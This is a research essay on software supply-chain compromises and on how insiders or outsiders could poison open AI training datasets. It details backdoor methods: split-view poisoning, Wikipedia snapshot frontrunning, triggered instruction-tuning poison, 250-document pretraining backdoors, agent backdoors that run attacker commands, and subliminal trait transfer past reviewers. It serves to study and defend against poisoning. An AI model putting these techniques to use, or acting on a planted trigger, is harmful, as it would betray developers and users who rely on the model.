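After two weeks of pretence, they used it at 00:21 UTC on 31 March 2026 to publish a version of axios that pulled in a malicious package, and released a second version about 40 minutes later. Outsiders detected the attack around 01:00 and began posting warnings on the project's page, but the attackers used Saayman's account to delete them. Another member of the project noticed the deletions, told the community and contacted npm, which removed both versions at 03:15, less than three hours after the first was published.

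The Hacker News (2026) attributed the axios attack to a North Korean group that researchers track as UNC1069. On 29 July, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, Amazon tied the same attackers to earlier incidents. *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, links axios, chalk, debug and a little-used package called typo-crypto to one group with medium confidence, based on shared code, methods and control servers. AWS thinks the group wanted money and used typo-crypto as a rehearsal in March 2025. A correction on 11 August limited the claim about deceived maintainers to chalk, debug and axios, so how the attackers got into typo-crypto remains unexplained.

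AWS also groups XZ Utils with these three compromises, as cases in which the attacker used a trusted position for a single attack. This obscures an important difference, because Jia Tan built a reputation over years, whereas the attackers of chalk, debug and axios used someone else's for a few hours. The owners of the hijacked accounts, or their colleagues, were still there to object.

### Two thefts from an AI project

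LiteLLM is open-source software that lets a program send requests to many companies' language models through one interface. Attackers released malicious versions of it twice in 2026. The published accounts of both attacks describe stolen keys and hijacked systems, with no sign that the attackers deceived anyone.

The first attack came on 24 March. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes two bad versions that were available for about 40 minutes on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. The LiteLLM team believes the attackers obtained its publishing credentials through Trivy, a security scanner that ran in its automated release process. *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) reports that the attackers who compromised Trivy had abused an automated workflow on GitHub. Datadog, a monitoring company, judged with reasonable confidence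 that this campaign and the axios attack were unrelated (Datadog Security Labs, 2026).

The second attack started with a file containing a master key, which someone at LiteLLM mistakenly posted to a public page on 27 May. The team noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that on 10 October an attacker used the key to get into an internal system and found a token there with full control of the project's GitHub organisation. The attacker used this token to steal tokens from two engineers with maintainer rights.

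LiteLLM normally requires a special account tied to a physical device in its office to approve each release. The team had relaxed this rule that week to release fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release between them. On 21 October the attacker pointed the release process at a lookalike copy of the project, started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's. LiteLLM's own system then built, signed and published the malicious version. An outside researcher reported it 26 minutes after it reached PyPI, and PyPI blocked it 77 minutes after that. Docker Hub, a site that distributes ready-to-run copies of software, carried it for just over two and a half hours.

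LiteLLM is AI software, but neither attack altered a dataset or a model. The March version collected passwords, cloud keys and environment variables, which are settings where developers often keep access tokens. The stolen data could plausibly include a token for someone's datasets on a model hub, but the accounts of the attack do not report this.

### How common is infiltration?

The table sets XZ Utils beside the cases with the clearest dates.

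| Case | How the attacker gained authority | Preparation | Time malicious version was available | First sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Useful work and promotion to maintainer | About 28 months | Five weeks | Slow logins |
| event-stream, 2018 | Asked for it | One to two months | 52 days | An odd warning in another tool |
| polyfill.io, 2024 | Bought it | A purchase | Up to four months | Public warning about the sale |
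| chalk and debug, 2025 | Fake npm email | Unknown | About two hours | Security company's alerts |
| axios, 2026 | Fake company and video meeting | About two weeks | Under three hours | Outside detection |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Leaked key, then stolen tokens | 11 days from first break-in | Under two hours on PyPI, over two and a half on Docker Hub | Outside researcher's report |

No earlier confirmed case combines as much patience with as much potential reach as the XZ attack. Jia Tan spent years on a way into servers around the world, while event-stream's attacker, right9ctrl, spent weeks on a scheme to rob the users of one wallet. Soon after XZ was disclosed, Russ Cox wrote that it seemed to be the first serious known attack of its kind on widely used open-source software. His remark is more defensible as a statement about ambition than as a literal claim, because event-stream had a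 comparable takeover, millions of downloads and a malicious version that reached the public more than five years earlier.

Only two of these cases, XZ Utils and event-stream, are confirmed infiltrations, while F-Droid and the OpenJS emails are suspected attempts. Thefts are far more common. Between August 2025 and October 2026 alone, attackers used stolen credentials or hijacked publishing systems in at least seven campaigns. Eriksen describes an August 2025 attack on Nx, a tool for building software, and a separate AWS post covers a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud. The others are the chalk and debug attack, the March 2026 campaign that hit Trivy and LiteLLM, the axios attack, LiteLLM's second compromise, and a May 2026 campaign in which, according to LiteLLM's incident reports (2026), attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two Python packages, including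 one from the AI company Mistral. These are well-known cases, and a full count would surely find more thefts.

The count of seven known thefts to two known infiltrations exaggerates the difference, because thefts are easier to discover. A real maintainer can disown a stolen release, but nobody disowns an infiltrator's. Outsiders noticed both known infiltrations through side effects that slightly better code would have avoided. Suppose, for illustration, that people eventually discover nine in ten thefts but only one in five infiltrations. The seven known thefts would then imply about eight in total, and the two known infiltrations would imply ten. Nobody knows the true rates, so the small number of confirmed infiltrations doesn't show that infiltration is rare.

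The count also leaves out infiltrators who have gained commit access but not yet used it. In April 2024, Chris Hughes of the security company Endor Labs said he suspected that many such attacks were under way and that some might already have succeeded (Meyer, 2024, *After a failed Linux backdoor attempt grabs headlines, open-source leaders warn*). AWS says it now sees attackers publish useful packages and maintain them for weeks or months before adding anything harmful, and sometimes try to join existing projects, but it gives no numbers and names no new infiltration. Hughes was guessing, and AWS sells security services, so neither statement can replace a count.

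Many people looked for other infiltrators like Jia Tan after March 2024. Nealon's search found no other likely infiltrator, and the OpenJS Foundation's alert reported only failed attempts. These results make a large number of clumsy infiltrations less likely, at least in the projects that people checked. They are much weaker evidence against careful infiltrations, or against infiltrations of open datasets, where nobody appears to have run a comparable search.

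## Who can change an open dataset, and what could a hostile maintainer do?

An infiltrator in a software project wants commit access. The same access would be more or less useful in an open dataset depending on where the content comes from and how many people handle it before release. Most public training data falls into one of four groups.

| Kind of dataset | Who writes the content | Who decides what goes in | What a hostile maintainer could change |
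|---|---|---|---|
| List of web addresses (LAION) | Website owners | The team that compiles the list | Captions, addresses and deletions |
| Periodic snapshot (Wikipedia, Common Crawl) | Wikipedia's editors, or website owners | Wikipedia's editors and moderators, or the people who run the crawler | The copied text, and when and in what order the copying happens |
| Collection of submissions (Super-NaturalInstructions, OpenAssistant, Aya) | Volunteers | Reviewers, moderators and whoever exports the files | Any example, and which submissions get in |
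| Filtered corpus (FineWeb) | Website owners, by way of Common Crawl | The team that writes the filters | The filters, or the text after the filters have run |

### Lists of web addresses

LAION is a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of image links with captions. *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, a report carried by ABC News, names its index as a source for the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. LAION (2023) says its largest list, LAION-5B, has more than 5.85 billion entries drawn from Common Crawl, which link to images but do not include them. The team collected the entries automatically and filtered them itself, and nobody submits entries.

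Carlini and colleagues studied an attack on datasets that list the web addresses and captions of pictures. They called it split-view poisoning because the maintainer and a later user see different things at the same address. After the maintainer records a picture's address and caption, the website's owner lets the domain name lapse. The attacker buys it and puts another picture at the old address. Anyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the attacker's picture with the original caption.

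Carlini and colleagues found that 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller list, were on expired domains. By buying the available domains with the lowest price per image, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year at 2023 prices. To find out whether anyone still downloaded such old lists, the researchers bought six domains for each dataset, served an error message in place of every image and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that someone had already poisoned a dataset this way, and found none.

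They tested the effect on a private copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten everyday labels, such as "apple", they took 1,000 pictures whose captions contained the word and replaced each with the same unrelated picture. A model trained on this copy gave the wrong label to six of the ten unrelated pictures.

To make a model mistake something else for an apple, Carlini and colleagues had to find 1,000 captions that mentioned apples and were paired with images at abandoned web addresses they could buy cheaply. A maintainer could skip this search because they control both the captions and the addresses.

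The maintainers of six of the ten datasets in the original study responded by publishing hashes of the images, so that users could detect a swapped picture. Three of the six were parts of LAION-5B, which LAION withdrew in December 2023 after researchers at Stanford found links in it to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION (2024) announced a cleaned replacement, Re-LAION-5B, and relies on the same hashes to keep unknown pictures out. However, the downloading tool that accounted for about three quarters of the requests in Carlini and colleagues' logs does not verify hashes unless the user switches this on (PyPI, *img2dataset*). Three newer datasets that Carlini's team examined after first releasing their study had no hashes.

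The cleaning of LAION-5B also shows in unusual detail how maintainers change a list of this kind. Two child-protection organisations gave LAION more than 16 million hashes of known illegal images and links, and Stanford supplied more. LAION removed 2,236 matching entries without opening any of them, since the images might have been illegal to view. Human Rights Watch separately reported 399 links to pictures that might expose children's private information. LAION could confirm the problem for only some of these but removed every match as a precaution. Outsiders had therefore changed the dataset, and the maintainers had good reasons for accepting part of the change on trust.

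LAION also wanted people with old copies to be able to delete whatever was missing from the new list. If it had removed only the 2,236 entries, comparing the two lists would have produced a directory of illegal pictures, so it also removed tens of millions of others that an automatic filter had scored as probably unsafe. This was sensible, but a hostile maintainer could hide almost any deletion the same way. LAION puts the original at 5.8 billion entries and the replacement at 5.53 billion, a fall of about 270 million, while the stricter of its two filters removed about 176 million. The rest may well have an ordinary explanation, such as duplicates or dead links, but a user who had only the totals could not tell an ordinary deletion from a malicious one.

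### Periodic snapshots

Wikipedia asks people not to scrape its live site and offers regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia instead. Developers who train on Wikipedia mostly use these snapshots. Anyone can edit an article, but other editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a bad edit made at a random moment is unlikely to end up in a snapshot.

In Carlini and colleagues' second attack, frontrunning, an attacker makes a malicious edit shortly before the page is copied into a snapshot. When the researchers studied the English Wikipedia in 2022, snapshots began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. The copying programs went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so the researchers could use the previous snapshot to predict when each article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour. An editor might undo the malicious edit an hour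 later, but the snapshot would permanently keep the bad version.

Researchers estimated that an attacker could have got bad edits into the copied versions of 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. About a third of the corrections they measured took more than an hour, which left enough time for a bad edit to be copied. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison, mainly because smaller encyclopedias are quicker to copy and the timing is easier to predict. Bans and limits on rapid editing would probably have kept a real attacker below 6.5%, but the estimate also assumes only one attempt per article, and an attacker could have tried again. The researchers made no edits. They reported the problem to researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, who acknowledged it before the study came out.

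The people who make the snapshots don't have to guess when an article will be copied. They could choose when to copy it, or change the text afterwards. On Wikipedia this would be risky, because the site publishes every edit with its exact time, and anyone could compare a suspicious passage with the article's history. An infiltrator might do better as a moderator, especially if snapshots were held back before release so that only trusted moderators could correct them, as Carlini and colleagues proposed. Moderators would then have a power over the snapshot that ordinary editors lack.

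Common Crawl has no public history of changes to check against. Web pages change all the time for innocent reasons, and no moderator reviews the changes. Carlini and colleagues point out that there is no trusted original to compare a crawled page with. If someone inside the project altered an archived page, the website's owner might be the only person able to recognise the change, and few owners have reason to look.

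### Collections of submissions

Of all open datasets, those that accept contributions are the most like software projects. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) describes a public set of 1,616 language tasks, each with written instructions and an average of about 3,100 examples. Eighty-eight people contributed, including students doing coursework. A contributor proposed a task on GitHub, where a program checked it for formatting errors and faults such as duplicate examples. One or two other contributors then reviewed it, typically over four to six rounds and several days. Finally, crowdworkers commented on the instructions for the English tasks, and a member of the team made corrections. The 576 tasks in other languages skipped this last step because good crowdworkers were hard to find for those languages.

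This was probably more review than Collin could give most of Jia Tan's work. Wang and colleagues asked reviewers whether the instructions were clear, grammatical and sufficient for an ordinary speaker to do the task. But the process they describe does not require anyone to read the 3,100 examples, the part a poisoner would want to change.

A year later, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, tested how bad examples in this dataset could affect a model. They tried to make the model classify any text containing a trigger, the name James Bond, as positive. They took existing examples, such as film reviews, and replaced people's names with the trigger. Then they selected texts that repeated the name and that another model classified as negative, since these should shift the target model most.

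The cruder version of the attack labelled negative texts as positive. With 100 of these among roughly 5,000 training examples, the model misjudged 92.8% of negative texts about James Bond from datasets it had not trained on. In the subtler version, every label was correct, and the model still misjudged 55.6%. Performance on ordinary text did not suffer in either experiment's main setting, so the usual tests would have given a developer no reason to worry.

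Another experiment by Wan and colleagues is more relevant to the difference between a contributor and a maintainer. They tried to make the model fail at any task whenever the trigger appeared. They kept the number of poisoned examples at 756 and varied how many tasks contained them.

| Tasks containing the 756 poisoned examples | Fall in score when the trigger appears |
|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 8.1 points |
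| 2 | 10.6 points |
| 18 | 8.0 to 43.5 points, depending on the training run |
| 36 | 42.9 to 46.0 points |

Someone who contributed two tasks would have achieved almost nothing, however many bad examples those tasks contained. The average contributor to Super-NaturalInstructions supplied about 18 tasks, and poisoning that many gave unreliable results in the experiment by Wan and colleagues. A maintainer could have spread the same examples over 36 tasks or more and got a dependable result. The comparison is rough, because the researchers chose the poisoned tasks at random and a real contributor's tasks might all be similar. It still suggests that an attacker would benefit from a maintainer's authority even in a project that accepts work from anybody.

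Wan and colleagues started their experiments with the poison already in the training set. They argue that correctly labelled poisoned examples would get past human checkers. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and neither does later work. In 2025, Tejedor and colleagues studied malicious code instead of film reviews, but they also supplied the training data themselves.

A shortage of volunteers also means a shortage of reviewers. *Aya Dataset* documents a project in which volunteers rated and edited the work of others who wrote in the same language. The median language had 15 volunteers, but Zulu and Sindhi had one each, who wrote every example and had no peer to review them. In 12 languages, five or fewer people supplied every example. Nothing suggests that any of these volunteers acted in bad faith, and without them some of these languages would have had no data.

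Even in languages with many volunteers, the team used the ratings for a public leaderboard, not to decide what went into the release. It included every original example in any language with at least 50 contributions. One person submitted 3,684 entries, at least some in the wrong format, which gives an idea of how much a single account could add. *Aya Model* (2024) describes a multilingual model trained on the dataset, excluding Wolof.

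To measure how well OpenAssistant's moderation worked, Kilcher and colleagues ran an abusive-language detector over 74,781 messages, of which volunteers and moderators had removed 3,422. The removed messages scored higher for every type of abuse. The moderators were evidently good at finding rude and obscene messages, but a poisoned answer would presumably be polite. Unlike LAION, which could not have published its illegal links, the team published the messages it had filtered out as spam in a separate file, so outsiders can check that part of the moderators' work.

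### Filtered corpora

A small team at Hugging Face made FineWeb from Common Crawl rather than from submissions. The team chooses rules for telling useful text from junk, applies them to the archive and publishes what is left. An outsider can only put a page on the web and hope that it passes the filters. Zhang and colleagues found a single tarpit page in FineWeb that had passed them.

A hostile member of such a team would have two options. They could add or alter text after the filters had run. The public filtering code would then show no sign of tampering, but its output would not match the published text. Or they could write a rule that looked like routine quality control but let through more text from certain sites. Anyone could read that rule and reproduce its results, but its purpose would be very hard to prove, because developers of filtered datasets make many such choices and most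 of them are matters of taste.

An infiltrator would have trouble joining the team. In *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects and reviewed earlier research on collaboration on model hubs. They report that most open models come from teams that work largely on their own and invite outsiders in after the release. Hugging Face users gather around a new model and then move on to the next, so few of them do the years of small jobs that made Jia Tan a credible maintainer.

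One exception is BigScience, in which more than 1,000 people helped to build the language model BLOOM. If teams that filter web text are as closed as most model developers, an attacker would probably have to get a job there, become a research partner or recruit someone already on the team, which is closer to ordinary espionage than to the XZ attack.

### How well does the XZ attack translate?

Jia Tan hid the backdoor in test files that people could not read. Anyone can read a dataset's text, but hardly anyone does, because there is too much of it. Super-NaturalInstructions has about five million examples. Reading them at five seconds each would take one person about 7,000 hours, or three and a half years of full-time work. Re-LAION-5B would take several thousand years. An attacker can therefore hide something in unread text almost as well as in a damaged binary file, as long as nobody is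 suspicious.

Once somebody is suspicious, a dataset is a worse hiding place than the XZ Utils files in which Jia Tan hid malicious code. Searching for a suspected trigger takes minutes, whereas specialists needed much longer to work out what Jia Tan's files did. But those files were harmless without a second piece of code to unpack them, which the attacker also had to hide. A poisoned example needs no such code and takes effect, if at all, when a developer trains on it.

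The release archive has a closer counterpart in a dataset's released files. Comparing Jia Tan's archive with the project's public code would have exposed the altered script. For a filtered corpus, the equivalent check is to rerun the public filters on the same part of Common Crawl and see whether the output matches the release. This is possible in principle, but it takes far more computing than comparing two folders of code, and few users have a reason to do it. For OpenAssistant, anyone checking the release would need the website's internal database to know what volunteers originally wrote. A maintainer who altered a dataset's files at release would probably face less scrutiny than Jia Tan did.

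Timing matters less to a hostile dataset maintainer than to Jia Tan or someone frontrunning Wikipedia. Jia Tan apparently had to meet the Linux distributions' spring deadlines. A Wikipedia attacker has to get an edit into a snapshot in the minutes before editors revert it. A dataset maintainer chooses the release date and doesn't have to race editors, but usually can't know when a particular developer will collect data for the next model, or whether the developer will choose this dataset at all.

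The analogy with Linux is weakest for old copies. Linux users expect to install new versions because old ones have known security holes, but researchers often need the version everyone else used so that they can compare their results with earlier work. An infiltrator who spent two years winning control of a finished dataset might therefore find that hardly anybody wanted the poisoned update. Carlini and colleagues note that a domain buyer can only affect people who download after the purchase. They also found that people rarely download the largest image lists whole, and tend to use smaller selections that others have already made from them. Old copies can even outlast a withdrawal. Somebody had kept what appeared to be the original LAION dataset on a Hugging Face page, where a notice titled *Access to this dataset has been disabled* now tells visitors to use the new version.

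Old copies also make crude changes easier to catch. Re-LAION-5B is supposed to contain only entries from LAION-5B, so anyone who legitimately kept the original list can check for added links or rewritten captions.

The attacker would be more likely to succeed with a dataset that people expect to grow, where each release adds text that no old copy contains. An urgent correction would also help. In 2024 LAION rightly urged everyone still using the old list to switch as soon as possible. Jia Tan's second malicious release, which stopped the Valgrind errors, also gave people a good reason to upgrade. A hostile maintainer could wait for a real defect in a dataset, or plant one, and include poisoned data in the release that fixes it.

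A dataset would also suit an attacker better than XZ Utils did, because it can be poisoned without a loss of performance that might alert someone. Freund found the XZ Utils backdoor because logins had become slower. In Wan and colleagues' experiment with 756 poisoned examples, the poisoned model scored 47.4 on text without the trigger, compared with 46.2 for the clean model.

The damage would also be harder to undo. Linux distributions removed the XZ backdoor by reverting to an earlier version, but replacing a poisoned dataset does not fix the models that developers have already trained on it. To warn those developers, the maintainers would first have to find out who they were. LAION now asks people to share their contact details before they download its list from Hugging Face, which would let it warn them.

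## How little would have to change, and would a reviewer see it?

A hostile maintainer can rewrite any row of a dataset, but each bad row increases the chance that somebody notices. Experiments published since October 2025 suggest that some backdoors need only a small and roughly fixed number of poisoned documents, however much clean text surrounds them. Researchers used to state the amount of poison an attack needs as a percentage of the training data, which made the largest models look fairly safe, since even 0.1% of their training text is more than an attacker could easily slip in.

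### Two hundred and fifty documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained half of the models, including all the largest, on about 20 tokens (word fragments, not login tokens) per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. The other half were smaller models trained on half or twice as many tokens per parameter. The largest models were trained on about 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest models at the standard ratio.

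The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. The documents were designed to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the output's perplexity by more than 50. Perplexity measures how hard text is to predict, so it is high for gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size.

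At the standard ratio of training tokens to parameters, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, but the backdoor was about as strong in both. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean text.

They found the same pattern with other behaviours. In one experiment, they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. In another, they poisoned fine-tuning, the shorter stage in which developers adapt a trained model to a purpose, so that the model would comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The fine-tuning result is more relevant to collections such as OpenAssistant,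 which developers use at that stage.

Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a gibberish test on models much smaller than the leading ones does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. Souly and colleagues left open whether complex behaviours need more poisoned documents, and whether a backdoor from early training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant.

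Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a filtered web dataset, with some poison mixed in. They then put each model through three stages of clean training to turn it into an agent that types commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command the attacker chose.

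When poison made up 0.1% of the text, or roughly 500,000 documents, the attack worked well on the largest model if the trigger could occur naturally in a user's request. The agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the figure for the largest model was only 10.5%.

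When the researchers reduced the dose to 2,500 documents, the largest model produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. That dose was ten times the one that reliably produced gibberish, so the result supports the objection about complex behaviour. However, Hu and colleagues tried the small doses only with the weaker trigger, so nobody knows how the stronger one would have done. All three models also read the same amount of text, so the experiment doesn't test whether the number of documents an attacker needs stays constant as datasets grow.

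For some kinds of poison, the share of poisoned data does matter. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) trained models to favour a particular person, country or religion. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, which is the same 40% share. An attacker with that aim would have to control a large part of the developer's training data. No independent team appears to have repeated the 72-model experiment or extended it to a much larger model, so the figure of 250 is best treated as a result for simple, triggered behaviour in models of moderate size.

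### The odds of opening a poisoned row

Suppose a dataset has 10 million rows, 250 of them are poisoned, and a reviewer reads 1,000 rows at random. Each row has a 99.9975% chance of being clean. The chance of seeing at least one poisoned row is one minus the chance that all 1,000 are clean:

P ≈ 1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

N is the number of rows in the dataset, k the number of poisoned rows and n the number the reviewer reads. With these figures, P = 1 − 0.999975¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.5%. The formula assumes the reviewer could read the same row twice, which makes a negligible difference here.

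A reviewer would have to read about 28,000 rows for an even chance of seeing a poisoned one, and about 120,000 for a 95% chance. At five seconds a row, reading 120,000 rows would take roughly four weeks of full-time work. Choosing which rows to read can help far more than reading more of them.

| What the reviewer reads | Where the 250 poisoned rows are | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
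| 1,000 rows from the whole dataset | Anywhere in 10 million rows | 2.5% |
| 1,000 rows from the latest update | All in that update of 100,000 rows | 92% |
| 100 rows from one contributor | All among that person's 5,000 rows | 99% |
| 1,000 rows from the latest update | Spread evenly over all updates | 2.5% |

Targeted review works well against a newcomer who submits everything at once, but much less well against a maintainer, who can spread the poison across old and new material or put it under other people's names. Spreading may also strengthen the attack, as it did in Wan and colleagues' experiment. If the maintainer rewrites rows that reviewers have already approved, a good response is to compare the new version with an older copy and read only the rows that differ, rather than millions. A large routine update could still hide a few hundred poisoned rows.

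The table gives the chance of seeing a poisoned row, which is higher than the chance of recognising one. If r is the chance that a reviewer who reads a poisoned row realises something is wrong, the formula becomes:

P ≈ 1 − (1 − r·k/N)ⁿ

A document that breaks into gibberish halfway through has an r close to 1. A correctly labelled film review that mentions James Bond unusually often, as in Wan and colleagues' subtler attack, probably has a low r. If reviewers recognise one poisoned row in ten, the 2.5% falls to about 0.25%. Some poison appears to have an r of almost zero, so reading more rows would hardly help reviewers find it.

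### When the row looks clean

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up, in which researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then train a "student" model on the remaining lists and ask for its favourite animal. The student sometimes says cats, although its new training data contained nothing about animals.

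A person who read all of those lists would find only numbers. The signal seems to lie in small differences between the numbers this teacher picks and those an ordinary copy of the model would pick. In the original experiments, the effect depended on the teacher and student starting as the same model, so an attacker would have needed to know which model the victim was going to train.

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. In one test, a student model that had picked up a preference for wolves named the wolf 50.4% of the time when the instructions at the start of the conversation matched those used in training. Without those instructions the figure was 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% for a model with no such training. The effect also disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters, and appeared only with LoRA, a method that takes less computation and trains a small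 add-on while leaving the original parameters unchanged.

Later results suggest that "artifact" is too strong a word. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, also saw a trait pass between models when they adjusted every parameter, though in most of those runs it faded as training went on. Draganov and colleagues adapted the idea to ordinary instruction data and transferred a bias between models from different companies. Their poison survived all 11 defences they applied to the data, but audits of the finished models sometimes detected it. Subliminal learning is an unreliable tool for an attacker, but it shows that a dataset can affect a model in ways a careful reader cannot see.

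Clarke and colleagues studied what happens when such data is mixed with clean data. They told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it continue number lists for a user called Michael. They kept only properly formatted lists, so the data contained no German. A student trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the same teacher had written for users with other names or no name, without the instruction to answer in German. A student trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

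Longer training does not explain the result. A student trained on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps still gave no German answers. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced at most 4% German answers.

Clarke and colleagues propose that training has to link the teacher's habit to one of two things that always occur together in the poisoned examples, the task of continuing a list or the name Michael. It tends to link the habit to the task, which is much more prominent. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, so the student answers them in English. The clean examples contain the same task without the habit, which rules out the task as the cause and leaves the name.

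A simple equation describes this. L is the strength with which the trait appears when the trigger is present, from 0 to 1:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·m))

In this equation, p is the number of poisoned examples, m is the number of clean ones, and q is how similar the clean examples are to the poisoned ones, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same task). The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and c is much larger than a. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the equation with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples reduces the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to about 76%.

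Those values are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but the researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the match is weak evidence. The equation also does not explain why 50,000 poisoned examples were enough on their own in a second model. The effect is better supported than the explanation, because it also appeared with old-fashioned bird names, with examples of cheating on tests, and in a small program that reads handwritten digits. In that program, the trigger caused errors on 9.8% of the digits the researchers had never poisoned, and adding clean digits raised that rate to 60.5%.

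These results suggest that projects that review submissions one at a time could miss poisoned data. A reviewer might read a suspicious batch, train a small model on it, find no bad behaviour and approve it. The rest of the dataset could then supply the contrast that makes the poison work. Super-NaturalInstructions was reviewed in roughly this way, with each task considered separately, but nobody has tested the effect on such a collection. The language-model experiments also covered only fine-tuning, on two small models. The type of clean data matters too, since training produced no German at all when general instruction data replaced the clean lists.

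Automated reviewers, like human ones, have difficulty spotting harmful training data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that such data can pass an automated screen similar to those Anthropic uses in production.

### No slow login to notice

Freund found the XZ backdoor because its extra code slowed the logins he was watching. Poisoning a model changes the values of its parameters slightly but adds no code. The model still does the same arithmetic with those values for each word, so it runs at the same speed.

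Ordinary quality tests are unlikely to help either. The largest poisoned models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after early training, against 58.3% for a clean model. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that random poison lowers a model's general quality more as the poisoned share of the data grows, but it tested much larger shares than a backdoor needs. If the relationship holds at very small shares, a few hundred documents among hundreds of millions would cause a drop in quality too small to measure.

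A backdoor can still be discovered if it activates without its trigger. On tasks that resembled the triggered ones but lacked the trigger, the poisoned agents of Hu and colleagues produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples. At that rate, a test of a thousand prompts would produce fewer than one such command on average. A product that handled a million such tasks a day could produce up to 600 a day, and somebody might well investigate, much as Freund did, but by then the developer would already have trained and released the model.

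### What filters and later training remove

Before training, developers filter the data they download, remove duplicates and sometimes have another model rewrite it. These steps remove a good deal of poison. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated an outsider who leaves comments on web pages in the hope that a model will train on them. They ran the altered pages through the public filtering steps behind Olmo 3's web data. Only 5.5% of the pages whose planted comments had survived text extraction passed.

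However, the filters were removing poor pages in general rather than detecting poison. Pages with their natural comments passed only slightly more often than poisoned pages, at 7.2%. Removing duplicate documents made no difference. Rewriting by another model removed gibberish-style poison, so it would have neutralised the documents in Souly and colleagues' main experiment. But about two thirds of planted false claims survived, because the rewriting model kept the meaning of the text.

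Graf and colleagues put an outsider's chance of success at 0.13% per page, after allowing for pages without comments and comments lost in extraction. At that rate, an outsider would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into a dataset. A hostile maintainer can add 250 rows after the project's filters have run, so only filters run by the developers who download the dataset could remove them.

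Filters designed to find poison have a mixed record. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of four filters on 100 poisoned examples hidden among 5,040 clean ones. Most versions of the filters found none of the poisoned examples, and the best missed more than half. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents a new filter for data that combines images and text, which caught at least 90% of the poison in each of 19 tests, while three existing filters averaged 47%, 37% and 7%. Those tests used known attacks, and an attacker who could practise against the new filter might get more poison past it.

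Even an imperfect filter could help if backdoors need a minimum number of examples. In the dataset of 10 million rows, a filter that removed 90% of poisoned rows and 1% of clean ones would discard about 100,000 good rows, a tolerable loss, and leave 25 of the 250 poisoned ones. That is far fewer than the 100 documents that failed to create a backdoor in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. An attacker who expected the filter could plant 2,500 rows so that 250 survived, but a reviewer who read 1,000 random rows before filtering would then have a 22% chance of seeing a poisoned one, up from 2.5%. Filtering and reading therefore work better together than either does alone, provided that reviewers can recognise a poisoned row.

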